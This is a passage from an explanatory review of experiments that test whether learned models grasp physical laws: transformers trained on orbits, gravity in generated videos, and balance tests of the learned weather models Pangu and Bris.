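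To see what improves the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the results followed the approximate formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, ten times as many bins make 1 − R² about 21 times larger, and it takes about 14 times as much data to compensate. With 7,000 bins and very large datasets, the improvement slowed, so more data alone might not have fixed the problem.

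A network can use exact coordinates instead of bins. Small errors then build up as it feeds its own predictions back in, and the predicted planet may crash into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With well-chosen noise, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

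But better coordinates were not enough to make the network compute forces accurately. That also depended on how many past positions it could use. When the time step Δt is short, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from its last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the star. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star. Positions before the last two add no information to the prediction.

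When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two past positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, this fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the lengths of the elliptical orbit's axes, and a vector giving its orientation and elongation, with an R² of about 0.998. The network with 100 positions predicted positions far ahead more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

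The network with the longer history apparently learned Kepler's ellipses, which follow from Newton's law as a special case, without learning the law itself. Training did little to favor the general law, since fitting ellipses gave better predictions.

A rough calculation suggests that the original data favoured ellipses even more strongly. Over steps of one week, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth by about 0.0145 AU, or about one bin width, from where it would be if it repeated its last step. For Jupiter, the shift is about one twenty-seventh of a bin. Rounding would hide Jupiter's acceleration in three neighbouring positions, so the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had to combine many positions to get it.

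The experiments of Liu and colleagues were simpler in that GM was 1 in every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position relative to the star. Their network never had to infer the star's mass, so the experiments did not test how Newton's law depends on mass.

There is another reason for caution about the R² of 0.999. Rearranging the equation above shows that

acceleration ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)]/Δt²

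The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can calculate the acceleration from them, however the network arrived at its prediction. Dividing by Δt² magnifies errors by a factor of 25 in this experiment, which may be why the force was less readable in the network with the longer history.

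### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a model by fine-tuning it, because a poor result might mean that fine-tuning erased what the model had learned. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze it and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They then compared the probe with other methods on 50 out-of-distribution tests.

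| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12% |
| Small neural network on frozen activations | 0.88 | 23% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the middle and later layers, where activations became very different from the originals. Speed and distance became harder to read from the activations, but mass did not. For Jupiter, the forces the fine-tuned model predicted had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

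The researchers support linear probes with a mathematical bound on the probes' error. Suppose a quantity s depends on a system's state x. In one short step, the state changes by Δx and s changes by about g·Δx, where the gradient g describes how quickly s changes with each part of the state. If a network predicts well, multiplying its activations h by a fixed matrix J gives approximately Δx, so the change in s is about g·Jh.

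The gradient g may differ from state to state, but a linear probe has only one set of weights, so the best it can do is use the average gradient. It therefore goes wrong in two main ways: the network's Δx may be inaccurate, and the average gradient may differ from the one that applies to the current state. With W for the probe's weights, this leads to

E[(Wh − Δs)²] ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + terms of order Δt⁴

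Here ε is the network's average squared prediction error, K limits how quickly the gradient can change, Var(x) measures how widely the states vary, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For momentum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so K is 0. For 1/r², the gradient is −2/r³, which is eight times as steep at 1 AU as at 2 AU. A separate probe for each time step avoids some of this difficulty, which fits its higher score in the table.

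The bound explains why physical quantities should be readable from a network that predicts well. But it applies equally to a network that predicts well by fitting ellipses, so it doesn't show which method a network uses. It also assumes that the network adds a predicted change to the current state. A transformer that chooses among thousands of bins doesn't do that explicitly, so the bound is only a rough guide for the orbit model.

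Internò and colleagues also used linear probes to read the total internal energy from networks trained on three simulations of gas. In a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the best network's probe correlated at 0.83 with the true energy under cooling rates missing from training. Symbolic regression gave an energy density of 1.48P, where P is the pressure, close to the true value of 1.5P. However, pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe only had to recover a quantity the network had received. This makes the result weak evidence that the network discovered a law.

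For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the correlation was 0.91 and the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the gas's density and v is its speed towards or away from the centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for kinetic energy. The term has the right units, but internal energy excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion, so the term probably stands in for something else.

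The most informative case is a supernova, which none of the networks predicted well. The probe had an error of 140%, correctly indicating that the network had not learned the physics. Fine-tuning the whole network gave an error of only 18%, evidently because it taught the network the answer during the test.

Fine-tuning can therefore hide knowledge that a model has or supply knowledge it lacked, which is a serious problem when using it to measure what a model contains. But the results on orbits are less conclusive than they look, for several reasons.

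The probe and full fine-tuning differed in their training data as well as their method. The probe learned from 10,000 trajectories with stars of many masses, while fine-tuning used data in which every star had the mass of the Sun. Some of the gap between their results may come from the narrower data.

Internò and colleagues' probe picked up a useful signal, but not Newton's law in full. A correlation of 0.91 does not establish an inverse-square law, because other force laws can correlate with it more strongly. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2 AU, a force proportional to 1/r has a correlation of 0.996 with one proportional to 1/r², and a force that decreases linearly with distance has a correlation of 0.96. The best formula they extracted from the probe was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. It was one of seven candidates, and a simpler one, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance.

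Vafa and colleagues also have some evidence, from Othello, that fine-tuning did not simply erase the structure. As they increased fine-tuning from 10 to 500 steps, the transformer's score for respecting boards fell from 0.78 to 0.71, but its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.59 to 0.63. If fine-tuning had gradually erased the board, both scores should have fallen.

Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish holding a structure from using it. The orbit transformer may well contain approximate information about forces, as the frozen probe suggests, but fine-tuning did not make use of that information, even though it would have made the new task easier. This failure matters to anyone who plans to adapt such a model to new problems, whether or not the information was there at the start.

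### From readable to used

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an extreme example in which the current state is perfectly readable but predictions are poor. In a simulation where a cart has to swing a pole upright, they gave the controller the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. Linear probes still recovered the current state perfectly, since the noise did not affect it. The controller did worse as the noise increased, because its predictions were wrong.

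*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in orbit transformers that also used 7,000 bins. Some of them were trained to output physical quantities as well as positions. Making a physical quantity more readable, or estimates of acceleration more accurate, did not reliably improve predictions far ahead. Training on angular momentum did improve them, even though the model didn't use that output when generating orbits. But angular momentum stays constant under any force that points towards a fixed centre, so this improvement doesn't show that the model learned the inverse-square law.

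As with modular addition, changing what happens inside a network gives stronger evidence than a probe. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, did this for a weight on a spring. Without friction, its position x and velocity v after a time Δt are

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where ω sets how fast it oscillates. The four factors that multiply x and v form a 2 × 2 table called a matrix exponential. A network could compute these factors, or it could use one of two standard approximations, which either combine several past steps or add up a limited number of terms in a series. Both approximations become accurate in the limit of short time steps.

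The researchers trained 25 small transformers and found traces of all three methods in the models' activations. At best, linear probes recovered each method's characteristic numbers with an R² of 0.84 for the matrix exponential and 0.66 and 0.67 for the two approximations. The probe results alone would therefore have supported three different explanations.

They then replaced some of each network's activations with values calculated only from the characteristic numbers of one method. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for either approximation. The most successful replacements with the matrix exponential had errors about ten times smaller than with the other methods. When the researchers calculated the replacement for a different time step, the networks predicted as if the time step had changed.

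Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that probes can read the approximations only because they are by-products of the matrix exponential. When they generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, probes recovered the other two methods about as well as from the real networks. The same could be true of orbits, because force and the shape of the ellipse are closely related. In both networks that Liu and colleagues compared, probes could read each description to at least about 0.9.

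The variety of the training data helps explain why the transformers in this case learned the exact rule rather than an approximation. Time steps ranged up to a full oscillation, far longer than the steps for which the approximations work.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the network may store the quantity in a form that the intervention misses. In a warm-up task where the output was w times the input, the researchers tried to make each network behave as if w were 0.5. This worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks and failed completely in 16. The evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction.

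In a similar experiment on an orbit model, one could double the force represented in its activations and check whether the next step bends twice as sharply. One could also increase the represented length of the ellipse and check whether the predicted orbit grows. Liu et al. and Internò et al. use probes instead, so their results show more clearly what the models contain than how the models use it.

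### What isolated orbits cannot settle

For one planet and one star, Kepler's laws and Newton's law give the same position at every moment. An ellipse with the star at one focus, together with Kepler's rule for how fast the planet moves along it, implies the planet's acceleration. This acceleration points toward the star and has size 4π²a³/(T²r²), where a is half the ellipse's long axis, T is the period and r is the planet's distance from the star. Data on such orbits therefore can't show that one description is right and the other wrong, but can only make one of them easier to learn.

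Many tests that seem new have the same weakness. Christou and colleagues changed the elongation of the orbits and the mass of the star, but Kepler's laws cover those cases too. They also cover the systems with several planets, because each planet orbits independently, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues. Dropping a stone straight towards the Sun wouldn't distinguish Kepler's laws from the law of gravity either, because a straight fall is the limit of ever thinner ellipses. Both give about 65 days for a fall from the Earth's distance.

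A third body would distinguish a network that computes forces from one that fits ellipses. Newton's law gives the force between each pair of bodies, and the forces on a body add together. Jupiter's pull on Saturn reaches about 0.5% of the Sun's when the two planets are closest, enough to move Saturn noticeably away from a fixed ellipse over time. A network that computes forces could in principle add this pull without learning a new law, whereas one that fits ellipses cannot account for it. Liu makes a related point about chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails, and suggests training on more varied tasks to get a model to learn Newton's physics.

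Another test would use an object that passes the star once and never returns. Its path is a hyperbola, but the force law is the same. A model trained only on closed orbits would have to apply the law to a shape that was not in its training data.

One could also change the law itself. If gravity weakened as 1/r^2.01, a nearly circular orbit would still look like an ellipse, but its long axis would turn by about 1.8 degrees per revolution. A network that computes forces from the usual law and one that continues fixed ellipses would both be wrong at first, so the useful measurement is how many examples each needs to adjust. The first has to change one function of distance, while the second needs a different family of curves.

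Liu and colleagues expect networks that compute forces to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation. The tests above would show whether they are right.

### Newton's law from real planets

An earlier project did recover the law from bodies that pull on each other. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on NASA data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data covered 30 years of motion in steps of 30 minutes.

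For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network takes the displacement between the two bodies and an adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector that acts like a force. The program gives the two bodies equal and opposite vectors, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the vectors on each body and divides the sum by that body's number, so the number acts as the mass in Newton's second law. Training adjusts the network and the masses until the resulting accelerations match the real ones.

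The network's accelerations were off by about 0.2% on average, but its predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The researchers then used symbolic regression on the part of the network that computes forces. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas. When they replaced the network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average mass error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The predicted orbits also became much more accurate.

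Some masses remained uncertain because a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on something else. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons and hardly affect the other bodies.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their success depended on the assumptions they built in. Their network had to find only one unknown function, and it learned from accelerations, which Vafa and colleagues' transformer never received. The result shows that a learner that already has the laws of motion can find the law of gravity from planetary data, but not that a general-purpose transformer would find it unaided.

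The network and the formula also differ in what one can derive from them. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to work at any scale, including for galaxies, but they expect the network to work only for inputs that resemble its training data. Fixing the masses in the formula and assuming a circular orbit gives Kepler's third law in a few lines of algebra.

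## Falling objects in generated video

A video generator is a model that turns a text prompt, and often a starting image, into a short clip. Most current ones are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it in steps. A number called the seed sets the noise, so the same prompt gives a different clip with each seed. Generators learn from huge collections of video in which objects often fall, so gravity is an obvious law to look for.

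Free fall is a simple special case of that law. Near the ground, a ball's distance r from the Earth's centre hardly changes, so its acceleration is practically constant at g = GM/r², about 9.81 m/s², whatever its mass. If the ball starts from rest and air resistance is negligible, it falls a height h in a time t, where

h = ½gt²

### Pixels and frames

Rearranging this equation gives a clip's effective gravity, g_eff = 2h/t². But a video shows pixels and frames instead of metres and seconds. If each pixel covers s metres and each frame lasts τ seconds, a ball that falls H pixels in n frames has

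g_eff = 2sH/(τn)²

One can count H and n but must assume s and τ. A file's frame rate only determines how fast a player shows the frames, and slow-motion footage has a normal frame rate too. If a ball takes 1.11 seconds to fall what looks like 1 metre, the video could show a 1-metre drop on the Moon, a 1-metre drop on Earth slowed down about 2.5 times, or a 6-metre drop on Earth at normal speed.

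A single clip can still test the form of the law, because H should grow as n² whatever the values of s and τ. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests free fall this way. But this test cannot show whether gravity has the right strength or is the same for every object.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, therefore put two identical balls in the same clip, at the same distance from the camera, and dropped them together from different heights. For the two balls,

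sH₁ = ½gτ²n₁² and sH₂ = ½gτ²n₂²

Dividing the first equation by the second removes s, g and τ, and with them the camera's focal length, which affects only s. What remains is

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

A ball dropped from 1 m takes 0.45 seconds to land on Earth and 1.11 seconds on the Moon. From 4 m, it takes 0.90 and 2.22 seconds. In both places, the ratio of the squared times is 1/4, the same as the ratio of the heights. If the balls fell at the same constant speed, the ratio of the squared times would be 1/16, and if they landed together it would be 1.

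The researchers also measured how much longer the upper ball takes to fall the distance that the lower ball falls before landing. In the example, the upper ball should be 3 metres above the ground when the lower one lands, which would be a lag of zero. This measure only checks that both balls move alike, so two balls falling at the same constant speed would pass it but fail the ratio test.

### Slow falls and unequal balls

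Thozhiyoor and colleagues rendered starting images of sports balls at known heights between 0.5 and 4 metres, in 75 scenes with one ball and 50 with two. They gave each image to six video generators, with a prompt describing the ball falling naturally under gravity.

| Generator | Mean effective gravity (m/s²) | Median (m/s²) | Range after rescaling time (m/s²) | Mean lag of upper ball (frames) |
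|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B (Nvidia) | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.4 to 70 | −2.8 |
| Cosmos 14B (Nvidia) | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1.8 to 76 | 4.0 |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.6 to 105 | not given |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.3 to 29 | 6.7 |
| Wan 5B (Alibaba) | 1.81 | 1.24 | 1.8 to 49 | −4.2 |
| Wan 14B (Alibaba) | 2.18 | 1.19 | 1.8 to 321 | 2.2 |

The averages lie between 1.51 and 2.27 m/s², close to the Moon's 1.62. The paper also reports 0.38 for a separate model that received the ball's correct path as guidance. Stating the height, the ball's diameter and the value of g in the prompt did not help much. Wan 5B's figure rose slightly to 2.06, and Veo 3's fell to 1.63.

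Correcting each generator's clips for slow motion by a single factor did not fix every clip. The researchers used 30 scenes to estimate how many times too long each generator's falls lasted, and the averages ranged from 2.1 to 2.8. They then divided the fall times in the other 45 scenes by that generator's factor. The mean effective gravity moved to between 9.4 and 13.9 m/s², but individual clips still ranged from about 1 m/s² to far above Earth's gravity. Each clip could still be slowed by a different amount, but that can't explain the two-ball results, because both balls in a clip would be slowed equally. In Veo 3's clips the upper ball was late by 6.7 frames on average, or 0.28 seconds at 24 frames per second.

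Thozhiyoor and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models do worse. Cosmos 14B did worse than Cosmos 2B on all the averages above. Wan 14B had a higher mean gravity than Wan 5B but a slightly lower median, because a few extreme clips pulled up the mean. In the two-ball test, Wan 14B's average lag was about half of Wan 5B's.

### What the gravity adapter learned

The researchers then fine-tuned Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips of single balls falling correctly. They used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to them. For a 3,000 × 3,000 table of weights, the correction is the product of a 3,000 × 32 table and a 32 × 3,000 table, so it has 192,000 adjustable values instead of 9 million.

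With this "gravity adapter", Wan 5B's mean effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², about 65% of Earth's, although individual clips still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. A similar adapter raised Wan 14B's mean from 2.18 to 5.51. Both models also improved on two-ball scenes, which were absent from the 100 clips. The average lag shrank from −4.2 to −0.95 frames for Wan 5B and from 2.2 to 0.14 for Wan 14B. Wan 5B's motion also looked more realistic in 12 scenes of a block sliding down a frictionless slope.

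Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that generators may already contain physical structure that training can activate, and that the main problem is how much weight the model gives that structure. The training used only a hundred clips, and the adapter has only 80 million values, compared with the model's 5 billion.

The adapter shortened the lag by more than faster motion alone would explain. Speeding everything up would shorten the lag, since the researchers measured it in frames. But raising gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 makes falls only about 1.9 times as fast, which would reduce a lag of −4.2 frames to about −2.2. The measured lag was less than half that long, so the two balls' motions also became more alike.

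Even so, the model could have produced this result without having learned a general law of gravity in its original training. The adapter may have learned how a dropped ball moves, and the model may then have applied that motion to each ball separately. The slopes would be better evidence of a general law, because a block on a frictionless slope at angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, and free fall is the special case where θ is 90 degrees. A model that gets the slopes right after fine-tuning on only vertical drops must have learned elsewhere how acceleration depends on the angle, presumably in its original training. But the researchers judged the slopes from images of the motion and reported no accelerations for them.

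As the dispute over orbit models showed, fine-tuning can also supply knowledge that a model lacked. As a control, one could train a second adapter on 100 clips that follow a false law, such as falling at constant speed. If it learned the false law just as quickly and generalized it to two balls just as well, the original result would be weak evidence for a latent law of gravity. If the true law were much easier to learn, the evidence would be stronger.

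### When researchers control the training data

Outsiders also don't know what commercial generators were trained on. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured shapes. The models received the first three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and had to continue the motion.

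The simplest task was a ball moving at constant speed, the special case of Newton's second law in which no force acts. After training on three million videos, a model with 310 million weights had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. The measuring method alone gave an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

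Kang and colleagues conclude from the errors that the models imitate the nearest training case instead of applying a rule. When the training videos contained only slow balls (speeds from 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), a ball that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two groups. In another experiment, where all the training balls were fast and some moved left and others right, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round.

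Colour matters most in determining which case counts as nearest, followed by size, speed and then shape. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. In scenes with several falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal when the training data covered 6 combinations of objects, but 10% when it covered 60. Errors on collisions also stayed small when training examples surrounded the new pair of speeds, much as with the curves and beams described earlier.

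### Generators in late 2026

In *Dreaming in Distribution* (November 2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues tested whether current video generators follow a scene towards an unusual outcome. They collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and mistakes and cut each one at the moment when the mishap became unavoidable. Without guidance in the prompt, the generators tended to return the scene to a routine action. Describing the coming mishap in the prompt brought the continuations closer to what really happened.

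The study did not measure gravity. Also, a language model wrote the descriptions from the footage before the cut, so part of the prediction took place outside the generator. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for falling objects, since an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described the fall.

Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, removed this help. They filmed 62 real drops, stopped the footage at the moment of release and did not mention the fall in the prompt. Runway Gen-4.5 and Google's Veo 3.1 still made the object fall and hit the ground in 94% of clips. Two other models, Cosmos-Predict-2.5 and MAGI-1, almost always left the object hanging in the air.

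When the objects fell, their motion was wrong. Veo's falls lasted a median of 0.21 seconds, close to the real 0.20, but their mean acceleration was only 4.47 m/s². Runway's mean was 5.35 m/s². Nvidia's Cosmos 3 came closest to real gravity with a mean of 8.09 m/s², but its standard deviation was 11.94. A fall can have a normal duration despite low acceleration if, for example, the object starts with a jolt instead of from rest. Veo also started the fall 0.94 seconds late and Runway 1.73 seconds late, which may be partly because they received only the last frame of the footage.

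For a newer version of the two-ball test, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, used starting images from real recordings. They calculated two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal, and scored each clip as

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂|/(F₁ + F₂)

A perfect match scores 1. If one quantity is three times the other, the score is 0.5. Clips in which the objects did not move in roughly the right direction scored 0. Real videos of falling balls averaged 0.934, while Wan2.2-14B scored 0.540, Veo 3.1 scored 0.524 and Google's newer Omni scored 0.295. The models' scores are worse than they may sound, because two balls dropped from 1 m and 4 m would score 0.4 whether they landed together or fell at the same constant speed.

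*Principia* also weakens the earlier claim about size, because Wan2.2-14B did much better than the 5B version, which scored 0.220. The two Cosmos models did about equally well.

Omni scored far higher when two blocks of different mass slid down identical ramps (0.852) and when a solid and a hollow cylinder rolled down them (0.784). But the blocks should arrive together, so a model that gave both the same motion would score 1 without representing anything about mass. The cylinders should arrive at slightly different times, but identical motion would still score above 0.9 by the formula. Falling balls are a harder test because their correct times differ greatly.

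Results across a wider range of physics are also mixed. The best of the eight generators Gao and colleagues tested scored 57.76 out of 100 on 40 tasks from mechanics, optics, fluids and other fields. One task uses another special case of constant gravity. A ball launched at 45 degrees with speed v rises to v²/(4g) and lands v²/g away, so its maximum height should be a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever the speed or the strength of gravity.

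### Asking for a different gravity

Replacing Earth's g with the Moon's in h = ½gt² gives the fall time on the Moon. A generator that had learned the law in this form should be able to do the same. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten generators for everyday scenes with several objects under gravities from 1.62 to 24 m/s². It estimated the gravity in each generated clip by simulating the same scene at many values of g and choosing the value whose motion matched best.

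Requesting a particular gravity had almost no effect on the gravity measured in the videos. Within each scene, the correlation between requested and measured gravity lay between −0.13 and 0.16 for all ten generators, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3, which had the smallest gravity errors, produced 11.8 m/s² in one clip when asked for the Moon's gravity. In 929 of 2,385 measurements, gravity was far off but events such as one object hitting another still matched the simulation, so judging a video only by its events can miss errors in gravity.

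Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, looked for the source of such errors in three older open models. In one, CogVideoX-5B, the measured gravity hardly changed with the request but varied clearly between seeds. Another model showed the same pattern with the bounciness of a ball. Averaging over seeds would hide this variation, because the average can be a value no single clip shows.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that neither a single default, such as Earth's gravity, nor imitation of the nearest familiar value explains the results. Their conclusion doesn't rule out the kind of imitation that Kang and colleagues found, in which models matched training cases by colour and size before speed. A seed affects how a clip looks, so different seeds might lead a generator to imitate different kinds of footage, each with its own typical speed. The test scenes were also very plain drawings, unlike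 most of the video that the generators learned from.

Fine-tuning can make a video generator respond to the gravity requested. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) describes a test case in which Wan2.2-5B ignored the requested gravity before fine-tuning, but afterward produced faster falls for stronger gravity. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 16 types of interaction and tested it on four others. Its typical gravity error on the new types fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version. The model therefore learned something general enough to carry over to new interactions. But the objects and the range of gravities were the same as in training, so the test does not show whether the model could handle a gravity outside that range.

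## Known limits as tests of learned models of weather, electrons and atoms

Nobody can work out tomorrow's weather or the energy of a large molecule by hand, but theory gives the answer for some much simpler cases, such as still air around a region of low pressure, electrons spread evenly through space, or two atoms with nothing else nearby. Researchers can therefore give one of these simple cases to a model that learned from complicated real ones and compare its output with the known answer.

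Such simple cases rarely occur in the training data, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. A correct answer still proves little if the developers built it into the model. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because an artificial input may cause errors that the model doesn't make on realistic inputs.

### An artificial atmosphere

Conventional weather models forecast by solving equations for moving air. Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to rival them, contains no such equations and learned instead from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It takes the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure across the globe and predicts the same quantities 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later, using a separately trained network for each time step.

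Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added disturbances to an average atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in the training data. An average atmosphere wouldn't normally stay as it is, so the researchers calculated how Pangu changes it in one step and subtracted that change every time:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + A

Here N is the network, x is the state of the atmosphere, x̄ is the average state and A is any steady heating that the researchers add. If the run starts from x̄ and A is zero, the right-hand side equals x̄ and the state stays there. Any change must therefore come from the disturbance.

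Disturbances spread gradually in all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments with Pangu. They had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in Pangu's training prevents this.

In one experiment with a learned weather model, warming the air over the western tropical Pacific by 0.1°C a day produced rotating winds on both sides of the equator, much as theory predicts for steady heating. Over 20 days, a chain of high and low pressure spread into both hemispheres, stronger in the northern, where it was winter. In another experiment, a dip in pressure east of Japan grew into a realistic winter storm within four days. The same dip produced much weaker storms under summer conditions.

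The hurricane experiment included a special case that never occurs in nature, a completely dry atmosphere. A weak low over the tropical Atlantic intensified only if its pressure started at least about 5 hectopascals below normal, and stronger lows quickly became hurricanes. But when the researchers set the humidity to zero everywhere, even a strong low died away. This is the correct result for dry air, because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. Pangu produced it even though the model has no equation for condensation and its training data contain no dry atmosphere.

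### From rest to balance

The remaining experiment tested a standard result about wind. Meteorologists often describe pressure by the height at which it falls to a fixed value, such as 500 hectopascals, about half the pressure at sea level. Where this height is low, pressure is low. Air accelerates down the slope of the 500-hectopascal surface towards the low, while the Earth's rotation turns moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere. The two effects cancel when the wind blows along the slope, neither up nor down it, at a speed of

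v = gs/f, where f = 2Ω sin φ

In this formula s is the slope, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation and φ is the latitude. Meteorologists call this state geostrophic balance. At 40° north, f is about 0.0000937 per second. If the surface drops by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres, s is 0.0001, and v is 9.81 × 0.0001/0.0000937, or about 10.5 metres per second.

Geostrophic balance is a limit of the full equations of motion. It ignores friction and becomes accurate as the Rossby number approaches zero. This number is the ratio of the air's own acceleration to the Coriolis acceleration caused by the Earth's rotation.

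Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500-hectopascal surface in Pangu's initial conditions by up to 100 metres over the western North Pacific and left everything else unchanged, including the wind.

| Time | Wind caused by the disturbance | Depth of the low | Turn expected on a fixed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 5 m/s, into the low | 89 m | 10° |
| 3 hours | Up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turned clockwise | 74 m | 29° |
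| 6 hours | Nearly along the slope | 58 m | 58° |

The last column is calculated for air that starts from rest on a slope that never changes, without friction. The air's direction turns through an angle of ft/2 in a time t, so at 40° north it would take 9.3 hours to turn by 90° and blow along the slope. Hakim and Masanam make the same comparison using a pendulum, whose swing turns at this rate as the Earth rotates. Pangu's wind blew along the slope after about six hours. The low had lost 42% of its depth by then, so the slope was not fixed and the difference isn't necessarily an error. The experiment therefore shows that the timescale is about right, but not that the timing is exact.

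A network could also reach the final state simply by making its input look more like ordinary weather, since real winds away from the tropics are usually close to geostrophic balance. But that would not obviously explain why the air first flows into the low and then turns clockwise. The three snapshots are also consistent with one another, although Pangu uses separately trained networks for steps of one, three and six hours.

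On the equator f is zero, so the formula for v would divide by zero and geostrophic balance does not apply. When the researchers placed the low there, Pangu's winds blew towards its centre and turned more slowly. They also turned in opposite directions on the two sides of the equator, as they should.

These results are good evidence that Pangu learned more than typical sequences of weather maps. However, Hakim and Masanam compared them with theory and earlier studies, and did not repeat the experiments in a physics-based model. Their evidence that Pangu gets the pattern of events right is therefore strong, but their evidence that it gets the exact numbers right is weak.

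### Winds that don't match the pressure

Later work on a more detailed model gave a less favourable result. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model...*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. The forecasts came from Bris, a learned model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute with grid points 2.5 kilometres apart over northern Europe. The researchers compared Bris with a physics-based model on the same grid and with the best available estimate of the actual weather.

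Bris had a smaller average error in wind speed than the physics-based model. But Pasquini and colleagues found that where the Rossby number was below 0.1, so that winds should be nearly geostrophic, Bris's winds matched its pressure field far less closely than winds did in the physics-based forecast or the actual weather. The mismatch also grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

They trace the problem to noise, small irregular errors that differ from one grid point to the next. These errors hardly affect the average error in pressure, but geostrophic balance depends on the slope of the pressure surface. For example, a false height difference of half a metre between two points 5 kilometres apart adds 0.0001 to the slope, which changes the geostrophic wind by about 8.4 metres per second at the latitude of the Netherlands.

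Replacing each value with the average over 13 × 13 grid points, a square 32.5 kilometres wide, brought Bris close to the physics-based model. Averaging works so well because it reduces the error in the slope by a factor of about 33, according to a rough calculation that assumes the errors at different points are independent and the slope is calculated from points two grid steps apart.

Bris matched wind to pressure at roughly the scale where it had the most training. It first learned from 43 years of global weather with grid points 31 kilometres apart, and then from only 3.3 years of more detailed data. Pasquini and colleagues say that this imbalance may have caused the faults, but that the cause remains unclear. They know of no faults this large in coarser models of a similar type, so their study doesn't contradict the results on Pangu.

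Close to the centre of a storm, the wind follows a tight curve and geostrophic balance needs an extra term. At a distance r from the centre, the wind speed u satisfies

u²/r + fu = gs

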